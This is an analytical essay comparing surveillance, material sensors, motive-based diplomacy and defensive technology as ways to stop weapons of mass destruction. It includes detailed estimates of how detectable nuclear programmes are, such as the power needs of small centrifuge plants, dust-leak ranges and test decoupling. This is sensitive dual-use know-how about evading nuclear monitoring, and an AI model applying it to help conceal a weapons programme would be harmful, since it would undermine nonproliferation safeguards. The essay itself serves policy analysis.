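*Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Databases from Daily Life* (Sweeney, 2005) describes a system for detecting outbreaks that shows how some of this could work. Hospitals, doctors and laboratories supplied anonymised records to a public health agency. If an algorithm found an unusual number of respiratory illnesses, the system released data that was somewhat more identifying. It released full identities only if further evidence pointed to an outbreak. Such a system could help doctors respond to a biological attack, but only after people had fallen ill.

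*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) applies the approach to planned attacks, including bioterrorism. It sketches a system in which AI inside a secure boundary studies rich data and reports only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case. Strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a court might issue a subpoena, and sensitive steps would need the approval of several key-holders. Drexler argues that capping the number of questions can block mass surveillance, because officials could not ask about everyone.

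The cap would limit what officials learn, but the AI would still have access to a lot of information about innocent people. In this respect Drexler's design resembles Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, in which software also monitors everyone and people see only what it flags. Drexler's controls are much stricter, and his sketch does not require anyone to wear a camera. Still, a design becomes less like a sensor that can detect only plutonium as it relies more on "rich information sources".

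Drexler finds better precedents in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect missile sites and production facilities, with limits on how often inspectors could visit and what they could examine. This let each side check certain facts while keeping its other secrets.

### What the programme needs

Sensors can replace surveillance of people only if a weapon requires a material that is detectable and rare in ordinary life. Uranium meets this condition fairly well. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter by Peterson and two colleagues, points out that the average person has no need to traffic in uranium, so monitoring for nuclear weapons intrudes little on private life.

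Biology does not meet the condition. Peterson had wanted to track the problem and not the people, but came to accept this. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote that preventing biological attacks would take monitoring comparable to that of a pervasive surveillance state. Inspectors would have to watch small laboratories where a few people use general-purpose equipment. The later chapter adds that "we may not be able to preserve our homes as privacy fortresses".

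Peterson and her colleagues therefore turned to an encrypted network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to humans only when it met criteria agreed in advance, which they called tripwires. They preferred this to surveillance by the state alone, which invites abuse, and to the writer David Brin's idea of letting everybody watch everybody, which would curb abuse but destroy privacy. They admitted that the network would be difficult to build.

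The sensors must also be close to the material. Fischbach claims that his network could easily detect a lone attacker's device even in sparsely populated regions. This is hard to reconcile with how radiation weakens over distance, unless a volunteer lives very close by. The network would cover crowded streets best, but an attacker may do most of the preparation in a shed or a rented workshop.

Finally, later governments would have to keep the limits that the designers set.

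### Would the limits last?

Critics of sensor networks fear mission creep, in which a system built to find nerve agent is later used to find drugs and then other things. Fischbach recognises the danger. A phone that reports radiation also has a microphone and a camera, and he accepts that many people see any large increase in government data as a step towards a society without privacy. Peterson also warned in Foresight Institute's *Smartphone projects foster discussion of ubiquitous surveillance* that data people gather about each other might one day undermine their freedom.

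Limits of this kind were technically possible at the NSA, but the agency was free to drop them and did so. William Binney, then a senior official there, started a monitoring system called ThinThread that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. Peterson and colleagues recount that the programme ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it.

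Supporters of the programme reply that engineers can make limits harder to drop. They can keep data encrypted and divide the keys among several bodies, so no single agency can widen a search. Garfinkel also suggests *zero-knowledge proofs*, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agency could use them to prove that it was still following an approved procedure without publishing the details.

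This reply is most convincing for simple hardware, because no software update can make a gamma-ray counter detect cannabis. But a mass spectrometer can identify many chemicals, and a DNA sequencer can read a person's genes as well as a pathogen's. Software would be the main limit on what those devices detect, and somebody could change it. Fischbach hoped these instruments would extend his network to chemical and biological weapons, so the expansion the network most needs would also have the weakest limits.

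Encryption can also make abuse harder to notice. The Foresight chapter observes that a system that hides data is hard to inspect, and that outsiders may see no sign of an illegal release of information. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, but the chapter treats the problem as unsolved.

Cryptography cannot stop a government from openly changing the rules. If a new law orders every key-holder to approve a search for drugs, the system will run it as securely as it ran searches for sarin. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools can enforce harmful information flows as well as good ones. Fischbach's opt-in rule gives the public some protection, because volunteers who object to a new purpose can switch off their detectors. But each volunteer who does so widens the gaps in coverage through which a real weapon could pass.

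## The view that safety should depend less on early detection

Because every detection system misses something, some people conclude that governments should plan for missing a good deal of weapons preparation. Kemp, the MIT engineer who hoped to surround countries with sensors for uranium dust, also wants governments to work on the reasons states seek nuclear weapons. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, favours defences such as clean indoor air, fast vaccines and secure software, which would limit the harm from an attack that nobody foresaw.

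Neither of them rejects monitoring. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin said that the world's intrusive controls on nuclear weapons had worked out well and were tightly limited to those weapons.

### Why states want the bomb

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could now build basic gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and that a secret centrifuge programme would be extremely hard to detect. If he is right, export controls cannot stop a determined state from making bomb material, and inspectors may not notice. He concluded that policy might have to return to institutions that focus on motives.

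In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that some states want nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, so other governments should try to reduce the threat, for example through a security guarantee from a powerful ally. Other states want the weapons for status. Kemp found this motive harder to deal with, but suggested building social norms until a leader who sought nuclear weapons would be "vilified, instead of worshipped".

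Kemp's best evidence is that most countries able to build a bomb have not built one. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to make weapons. He thinks that most such states face no serious threat and value their economic and political ties more than they would value a bomb. He also thinks norms matter. The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and nearly all states have since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

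This record shows that countries able to make a bomb do not always make one. It is weaker evidence that motives alone explain the restraint, because these countries were also subject to inspections and export controls. Italy also had American protection through NATO, which a state without allies would not have.

Kemp's precedent for a stronger norm is less convincing. He said that the few dictators who built chemical weapons became outcasts and that their regimes eventually collapsed. But Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons in the 1980s and stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003. Another dictator might conclude from this that Saddam should have had a nuclear weapon. Kemp had a similar worry, that American support for the Arab Spring uprisings and the 2014 crisis in Ukraine could lead states to reconsider the value of nuclear arms.

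He named the difficult cases himself, and they are also the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb: North Korea, which has few international ties to lose; states such as Iran that believe they have made enemies of the superpowers; and any state whose existence is at stake.

Kemp considers a world of states that could build weapons but choose not to "highly preferable" to one with more nuclear arsenals, which seems right. But a country's motives can also change faster than its industrial capacity. If a new leader comes to power or an alliance breaks down, a country that already has enrichment plants could decide to build weapons and leave other countries little time to respond.

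Inspectors would therefore still be needed, because a state that has decided against nuclear weapons needs some way to convince its neighbours of this, or they may start programmes of their own out of fear. Kemp would keep technology controls too. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, he thinks they still help against advanced centrifuges, other routes to the bomb, and states such as Libya whose own institutions struggle to run a research programme. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* presents his article as a call to rebalance policy towards motives, and adds that the question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

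### Defences that work against any attacker

Buterin set out his approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it *d/acc*. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

The idea of steering technology in this way dates back at least to 2002, when Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the principle that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He includes better tools for finding secret weapons programmes in the protective group. Buterin's list is weighted towards technologies that still help after an attacker has gone unnoticed.

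In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His example is Covid, which he says may have come from government-funded research. That origin is still disputed, but there is better evidence for his other point, that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

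Better defences can also reduce the demand for surveillance. In the 2023 essay, Buterin argues that a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, and that faster vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

### A plague in filtered air

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagines an attacker releasing a "super plague". Each infected person passes it to 18 others, 45 per cent of patients die, and symptoms take a long time to appear. He says that with today's defences, it would reach every major city before anyone had worked out how to respond.

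In his better-prepared world, wastewater tests and analysis of public social media posts reveal the outbreak early. Filters or ultraviolet light remove the virus from indoor air in about a minute, compared with about an hour now, and cut the number of people each patient infects from 18 to 9 or fewer. Laboratories then use the virus's genetic sequence to develop a targeted vaccine within days, perhaps as a nose spray that people can give themselves.

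Halving the spread would not stop this plague, because an epidemic grows as long as each patient infects more than one other person. At 18 infections per patient, one case leads to about 105,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection (18⁴). At 9 per patient, the outbreak passes that number in the sixth round. Filters alone would delay the outbreak by one or two rounds. That delay could be very valuable if a vaccine takes days, but nearly useless if it takes a year.

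Filters could do much more against a less contagious disease. Buterin's 2025 essay describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042, when people carry pocket air testers. About 60 per cent of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out. If filters halve the spread and those 60 per cent neither catch the disease nor pass it on, the spread falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of its original rate. That would stop any disease that starts below five infections per patient, but the super plague would still cause 3.6 infections per patient.

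Both assumptions are optimistic. Masks leak, and clearing a room's air in one minute means sixty air changes an hour, far more than ordinary ventilation provides. Filters also protect people less when they talk face to face. Buterin offers the halving as a plausible guess and cites no trial.

For software, he describes an arms race that defenders could win. If both sides have an AI that finds every bug, developers can run it before releasing their code and leave attackers nothing to exploit. He also points out that anyone who can break into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. This is better evidence than a thought experiment because anyone could attempt the theft. But owners of cryptocurrency have an unusually strong incentive to protect it, and the system can survive many individual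 thefts, while a single successful attack on a power grid could be much worse.

Air filters and software do not protect people from a nuclear explosion. Buterin suggests resilience instead. He says broken supply chains would cause most deaths in a serious nuclear war, so local solar power and food production could save many people outside the cities that were hit.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom doubts that changing motives would work against weapons that individuals can make. If any one person could devastate civilisation, governments would have to ensure that nobody was willing to do so. He is more hopeful about states, because there are far fewer of them. A weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the rival states were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. His objection is strong against a policy of dissuading every terrorist, but Kemp was writing about governments.

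He also replies that protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, and that attackers may keep the advantage even after both technologies mature. Nuclear weapons may already be an example. Buterin accepts part of this in *My techno-optimism*, where he says that defensive solutions "don't work in all domains" and that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armour.

An imperfect defence can still be worth a lot. An attacker who wants money or political concessions has less reason to attack if the damage will be small. Someone who wants to kill everyone may attack anyway, but will kill fewer people.

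Bostrom's own arithmetic helps show how good a defence would have to be. Halving the deaths from each attack would help as little as halving the number of potential attackers. But a defence that cut deaths a hundredfold would cover two of his three to six tenfold ranges, or between a third and two thirds of the possibilities. A reduction that large is conceivable for a contagious disease, because if vaccines and filters together bring the spread below one infection per patient, an outbreak that might have killed millions could end after a few thousand cases.

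Even effective surveillance would miss some attacks. If 8,000 people tried to carry out an attack and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would succeed. If each attack could kill billions, everyone would depend on existing vaccines and filters. Detection and defence also work well together. If police stopped 90 per cent of attacks and defences prevented 90 per cent of the deaths from the rest, 1 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred would remain, as long as the attacks the police missed were not also the hardest to defend against.

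### Time, money and open tools

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI, who argued that his defences might take decades to build, while dangerously capable AI might arrive within a few years. He responded with two proposals. The milder one is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment.

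If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. Consumer computers would be exempt. So when he fears that defences will come too late, he turns to controls on large machines, which are more like nuclear inspections than cameras on people.

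Funding is another problem. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires the essay but points out that markets often undersupply safety, and that Buterin does not say what should change. Liability is a partial answer to this undersupply. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many useful measures against disease would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most, but were still not happening. Some of the work he describes exists only because a donation raised far more than he expected. In 2021 he gave an Indian Covid relief fund a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, expecting it to raise at most $25 million. It raised about $470 million, and part of that paid for open-source research on airborne disease.

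Buterin and Bostrom disagree most directly about who should have the tools. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that Buterin responded to the vulnerable world hypothesis in December 2025 by calling for defensive technology that is "open and available to everyone". In the interview he imagined a "bio printer" in every village that could make vaccines. Bostrom would prefer a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone else, because widely available machines could also help an attacker. Nobody has shown whether such machines would help defenders or attackers more. Air filters don't raise this concern, so the case for distributing them widely is much stronger than the case for distributing biological equipment.

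### Where the three views part

Bostrom, the advocates of material sensors, and Kemp and Buterin differ in how much they trust governments. They also disagree about several questions of fact:

- **How small can a project be and still show?** Bostrom's argument is about weapons that give off nothing distinctive, and Kemp believes that even a state's enrichment plant can be hard to find.
- **Can records of purchases replace watching people?** If every builder has to buy something rare, investigators could start with the item and look at only a few customers. If common goods are enough, they would have to start with the customers.
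- **What remains to be detected when the work is digital?** A large computing site uses a lot of power, but someone writing malicious software on a laptop does not. Buterin would make the target harder to break into, which helps only if defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers use them.
- **How many false alarms would a system make?** Inspectors can visit a handful of suspicious buildings a year. A system that flags thousands of harmless people a day would exhaust its staff and intrude on many lives, even if it rarely missed a real attacker.
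- **Does monitoring places spare people at all?** People work in laboratories, live in heated houses and carry the phones that would measure radiation. A sensor that records nothing about them may still send an inspector to their door.

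## How small a nuclear programme can be before it stops showing

Nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest to detect by monitoring places and materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are slow to make and which very few people need for anything else. If this monitoring can miss a nuclear programme, it will probably do worse with weapons that are easier to make.

How visible a programme is depends mainly on whether it makes plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant to extract it from the used fuel. Highly enriched uranium requires a conversion plant, which turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas, and an enrichment plant, which raises the gas's share of the isotope uranium-235.

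| Activity | Signature | Method | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a reactor | Heat | Infrared satellites | Worldwide, under clear skies | Factories give off heat too |
| Running a reactor | Antineutrinos | Tanks of light-sensitive liquid | Tens of metres for a small detector | A distant detector would have to be enormous |
| Reprocessing | Krypton-85 | Air samples | Varies with wind and background | Commercial plants release the same gas |
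| Uranium conversion | Uranyl fluoride dust | Air filters | 200–300 km in one model | Nobody has proved a suitable detector |
| Centrifuge enrichment | Very little | Wiping surfaces inside the plant | A few kilometres at most from outside | Inspectors must already know where it is |
| Test explosion | Ground tremors, radioactive xenon | Seismometers, air samplers | Worldwide above about 500 tonnes of TNT | Small explosions resemble mining and earthquakes |

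### Reactors and reprocessing plants

As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly a bomb's worth. A reactor that made this much in a year would give off about 8,000 megawatt-days of heat, or 22 megawatts on average. Its builders could not reduce this heat much, because the same chain reaction produces the heat and the plutonium.

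Infrared satellites can look for the heat as it leaves buildings or enters rivers and the sea. Kemp told MIT News that a country could hide the heat, but not simply. The harder problem for an analyst is telling it apart from heat from ordinary sources, since 22 megawatts is only about twice what a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips uses.

A reactor also emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, so shielding cannot hide them. Almost all of them pass through detectors too, which makes them hard to detect. In the 2000s, a detector containing less than a tonne of liquid, about 25 metres from a reactor core at San Onofre in California, could show within hours whether the reactor was on. This is useful at a site that inspectors already know about.

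Searching for a reactor from far away is much harder. The KamLAND experiment in Japan used 1,000 tonnes of liquid and recorded 54 antineutrino events in its first 145 days, mostly from power reactors about 180 kilometres away. Together, those reactors gave off roughly 70 gigawatts of heat. At the same distance, a 22-megawatt reactor would produce about one event every twenty years in the same detector.

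Reprocessing releases gases trapped in the used fuel. The radioactive forms of xenon mostly decay within weeks, so they are better evidence of a running reactor or a recent explosion than of reprocessing. Krypton-85 has a half-life of nearly eleven years and hardly reacts with anything, so it can travel a long way downwind. For the same reasons, krypton-85 from decades of commercial reprocessing has built up in the atmosphere. A small secret plant would stand out more where the air contains little krypton-85 than downwind of a large commercial plant, so no single detection range applies everywhere. Kemp adds that a country could trap the gases before they escape.

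### A bomb's worth of enrichment on one generator

Analysts measure enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). The number of units depends on how much uranium a plant processes, what it starts with and how far it enriches the product, but not on the technology, so analysts can use it to compare different kinds of plant. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a lecture by an engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a rule of thumb of about 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into one bomb's worth. Inspectors define one bomb's worth as highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

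The first large enrichment plants used *gaseous diffusion*, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. A commonly cited figure for its electricity use is 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Boyer says that centrifuges, which spin the gas, use a fiftieth as much, or about 50 kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average power for one bomb's worth a year is:

- gaseous diffusion: 5,000 × 2,500 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,430 kilowatts
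- centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 29 kilowatts

Twenty-nine kilowatts would supply about two dozen American homes, or 22 Nvidia H100 chips. A country's first centrifuges would probably be less efficient, but even if they used five times as much electricity, the plant would need only about 143 kilowatts.

This agrees with Kemp's description in a 2014 article, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). A centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. It would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and might cost as little as $20 million.

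Kemp contrasts it with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which covered 44 acres under one roof and employed about 12,000 people at its peak. By 1945, it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The 1.4 megawatts in the calculation above makes diffusion seem easier to hide than it was. A small diffusion plant is impractical because each stage separates so little that more than a thousand are needed.

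The old diffusion plants were well suited to satellite monitoring. In 2001 Bernstein, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, suggested that analysts could use cheap commercial thermal images to monitor the large plants in the United States and France, and possibly two in China, a total of only five.

Thermal images would be nearly useless for detecting the cafeteria centrifuge plant. If its roof covered 500 square metres and all 29 kilowatts escaped through it, the extra heat would be 58 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 from strong sunshine. At night the extra heat would look like ordinary heating. A reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off 22 megawatts, about 760 times as much heat as the centrifuge plant.

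How small a programme site monitoring can detect therefore depends on whether the country makes plutonium or enriches uranium. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year is a substantial industrial site, while an enrichment plant that supplies one bomb a year can look like a small workshop from outside. Kemp thinks nearly all states could build such a plant. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret studies by the American and British governments.

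### Looking for the conversion plant

Centrifuges leak very little, because the gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, wrote that there was no publicly known way to identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away. He suggested looking for the conversion plant that supplies it.

He reasoned that centrifuges are useless without uranium hexafluoride. If inspectors keep track of all the gas that a country openly makes and imports, a secret enrichment plant has to get its supply from smugglers or from a secret conversion plant. Finding such a conversion plant would be strong evidence of hidden centrifuges elsewhere.

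Conversion plants hold uranium hexafluoride gas above atmospheric pressure, so leaks go outwards, and the escaping gas forms uranyl fluoride dust. A detector would have to recognise the fluoride rather than just uranium, because ordinary rock contains about 1.7 parts per million of uranium and the wind carries rock dust everywhere. The uranium in natural dust is usually an oxide.

Kemp modelled a conversion plant just large enough to supply uranium for one bomb a year. He assumed that it leaked as badly as an American plant of the 1960s, which came to about 10 grams a day. He used a weather model to simulate the plume from an airport in central Texas in January 2003. At 200 to 300 kilometres, the dust made up about one part in a billion of the particles in typical city air.

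Many laboratory methods can detect other substances at one part in a billion, or even a tenth of that, but Kemp could not identify one that was certain to work for uranyl fluoride in a dirty air filter. He also assumed that no legal conversion plant nearby would confuse the result. The plume in his example spread farther than in about 70 per cent of his simulations, so the weather he chose was better than average for detection.

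Detection also depends on the level of background particles in the air. Clean country air holds about 4 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, compared with 100 in a large city, so the same trace of uranyl fluoride would be 25 times more concentrated on a rural filter than on an urban one. Desert air can hold more than 1,000 micrograms, which would dilute the trace at least tenfold compared with city air.

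In Kemp's 2008 model, a plant released about 240 grams of uranium for every tonne it converted. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) weakened that estimate with figures from plant operators. A plant in Metropolis, Illinois, which Kemp called "notoriously leaky", released 16.45 grams per tonne, about 15 times less than in the model, and a well-run Canadian plant released 3.65 grams, about 66 times less.

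If a secret plant leaked like the one in Metropolis, its dust at 200 to 300 kilometres would make up about 0.07 parts per billion of the particles in city air, slightly below the 0.1 that Kemp thought many methods could detect. The useful range would therefore be shorter, though he did not recalculate it. An inexperienced team might run a dirtier plant than any of these companies, but inspectors can't assume that.

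Even so, Kemp's choice to look for conversion rather than enrichment holds up. At the commercial rates, a conversion plant handling the 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year in his model would release 46 to 206 grams. He also calculated an emission rate for the centrifuges at Capenhurst in England from a report by their operator, Urenco. At that rate, 5,000 SWU of enrichment would release less than a tenth of a gram. The ratio is uncertain because Capenhurst is a single site that filters much of its air, but the conversion plant would probably leak hundreds of times more uranium than the centrifuges.

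Accidents would be much easier to detect. In Kemp's model, a spill of 200 kilograms left dust at 400 to 800 kilometres that was at least ten thousand times more concentrated than the dust from routine leaks at half that distance. But an Oklahoma plant that filled about 11,600 cylinders had only one complete release, and a small secret plant would fill about one cylinder a year. At the same accident rate, it would have a complete release about once in 10,000 years. Kemp did not trust this figure much, because most American plants have had some kind of cylinder accident and beginners make more mistakes.

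### Dust on the walls

Once inspectors are inside a plant, they can learn a lot from tiny traces. They wipe surfaces to collect swipe samples, which Boyer calls a powerful tool for finding highly enriched uranium where a country has declared none.

He also warns about contamination and a site's history. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, an Iranian site that was supposed to make only low-enriched uranium. Much of the evidence later suggested that the particles had come from Pakistan on second-hand equipment, which Iran had obtained through the smuggling network of the engineer A. Q. Khan.

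Swipes do not locate the plant. Kemp hoped his network of dust sensors could narrow the search to a few buildings or city blocks, so that inspectors could ask to look inside.

### How governments found the hidden plants

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern Syrian desert. American officials said the following April that it had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. They had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The best evidence was photographs taken inside it, which Israeli agents reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer.

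A reactor is the most conspicuous part of a plutonium programme, but Syria's had not started up, so it gave off no heat or radioactive gas. Syria had also enclosed it in a plain, box-shaped building. IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles at the site, and in 2011, nearly four years after the building was destroyed, the agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

People also revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An exiled opposition group described the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, though it said the plant would make reactor fuel. American analysts then found the site in commercial satellite images and identified it as a likely enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it, and some researchers suspect that one of them gave the exiles the information.

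Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about the plant, and a few days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew. American officials said they had watched the site for several years. They did not publish their sources, so it is unclear how much they learned from informants and how much from satellites or intercepted messages. A satellite can photograph tunnelling, but governments also dig tunnels for many purposes other than enrichment.

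In the 2018 interview, Kemp said that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence, not IAEA inspections. But the two work together. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors had made at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared programme. Without that access, a tip from an informant would have remained unverified.

North Korea built both a plutonium reactor and a uranium enrichment plant at its Yongbyon complex. American satellites spotted the reactor while it was under construction in the 1980s, and for years analysts could tell when it was running from the steam above its cooling tower. Outsiders did not publicly identify the later enrichment plant until North Korea showed it to the American scientist Siegfried Hecker in November 2010. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges.

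Arms Control Wonk (2014), a specialist blog, notes that North Korea had built the plant so quickly that most analysts assumed it was not the country's first, and they had been looking for an earlier one for years. American intelligence had known since 1996 of an underground site at Hagap and had variously suspected a reprocessing plant, an explosives test site and a buried reactor. One analyst later reported that it might just be an archive for the ruling party, but outsiders never established what it was.

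North Korea is also hard to spy on. Kemp (2013), in *Is This Where North Korea Makes Its Centrifuges?*, writes that the country is too closed for the usual methods and that intelligence agencies often disagree about it. Kemp noticed a machine in state media pictures of Kim Jong Un visiting a tractor factory, and it made him wonder whether centrifuges were made there. In September 2024, state media published photographs of Kim walking between rows of centrifuges but did not name the site.

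As far as the public record shows, no long-range sensor for heat, gas or dust first identified any of these secret plants. Satellites helped identify most of them, but someone usually had to explain what a building was for. This sample is biased because it includes only plants that have been found. It also leaves out anything that governments learned from secret sensors.

The record weakens the case for tracking materials without monitoring people, but it also gives little support to monitoring everyone. The useful informants were exiles, officials and others close to a weapons programme, and a national programme with dozens of engineers and technicians gives an intelligence agency several people to approach. Watching a few hundred such people is still monitoring people, but it is far more limited than making everyone wear a camera.

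### What inspectors could not account for in Iran

By late 2026 the IAEA could no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme, which it had once inspected closely. Israel and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran did not let inspectors return to any of them. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors had since inspected only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent.

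The most worrying gap concerned 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives this quantity as the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. The agency could not establish how much remained, in what form, or where. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by mid-November 2026 there had been none for seventeen months.

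The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2025 that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. If all of the stockpile was 60 per cent uranium-235, it contained about 265 kilograms of that isotope, between ten and eleven times the 25 kilograms that inspectors count as enough for one bomb.

Enriched uranium is harder to find than a plant that is still enriching it. The material needs no power, makes no noise and gives off weak radiation that detectors can pick up only at close range. Trucks can move it in small cylinders. Because most of the separative work is already done, a plant that enriched it the rest of the way to weapons grade could be even smaller than the cafeteria-sized plant Kemp describes.

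Inspectors also could not locate one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that the attackers had targeted.

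Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. The Associated Press reports that the United States had meanwhile offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, an open attempt to recruit informants while inspectors were shut out.

None of this shows that Iran was building a bomb in late 2026. The IAEA lacked the evidence to confirm it or rule it out, and called the situation "a matter of proliferation concern". Better sensors would have helped only a little, because the agency knew which sites it wanted to visit but could not get into them.

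### A small tremor in western China

A full-sized nuclear test is one of the easiest weapons activities to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of instruments that record ground tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. CTBTO (2026) puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

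Tremors show that something exploded, and radioactive gas can show that the explosion was nuclear, but the gas is a less dependable sign. A station in Japan picked up radioactive xenon 55 days after North Korea's February 2013 test, about 1,000 kilometres away. The monitoring network found none after the 2009 test. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so analysts have to rule them out as the source.

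On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

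The CTBTO replied the same day that it had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February it added that at 9:18 UTC its stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. It said these data alone were not enough to judge the cause with confidence.

The two statements are compatible. The network recorded a signal at the time American officials gave, but it was too weak to identify. The estimated positions of the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, although positions for such weak tremors are rough.

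NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. Its pattern could fit an explosion, but earthquakes sometimes look the same, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Satellite images did not settle whether China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area taken in March and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that Lop Nur is large and that an underground test might leave nothing visible from above.

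DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called *decoupling*. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found decoupling had reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and might reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock. A 300-tonne test in rock would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur's salt lake suits decoupling, but Liang points out that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock, so the lower factors for rock seem more relevant.

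The network can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes in places where it has recorded explosions before. A 2020 report that Liang cites suggested that analysts could use old recordings from known test sites to detect underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. So a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes might still produce a detectable tremor, though proving that the tremor came from a nuclear weapon would be much harder.

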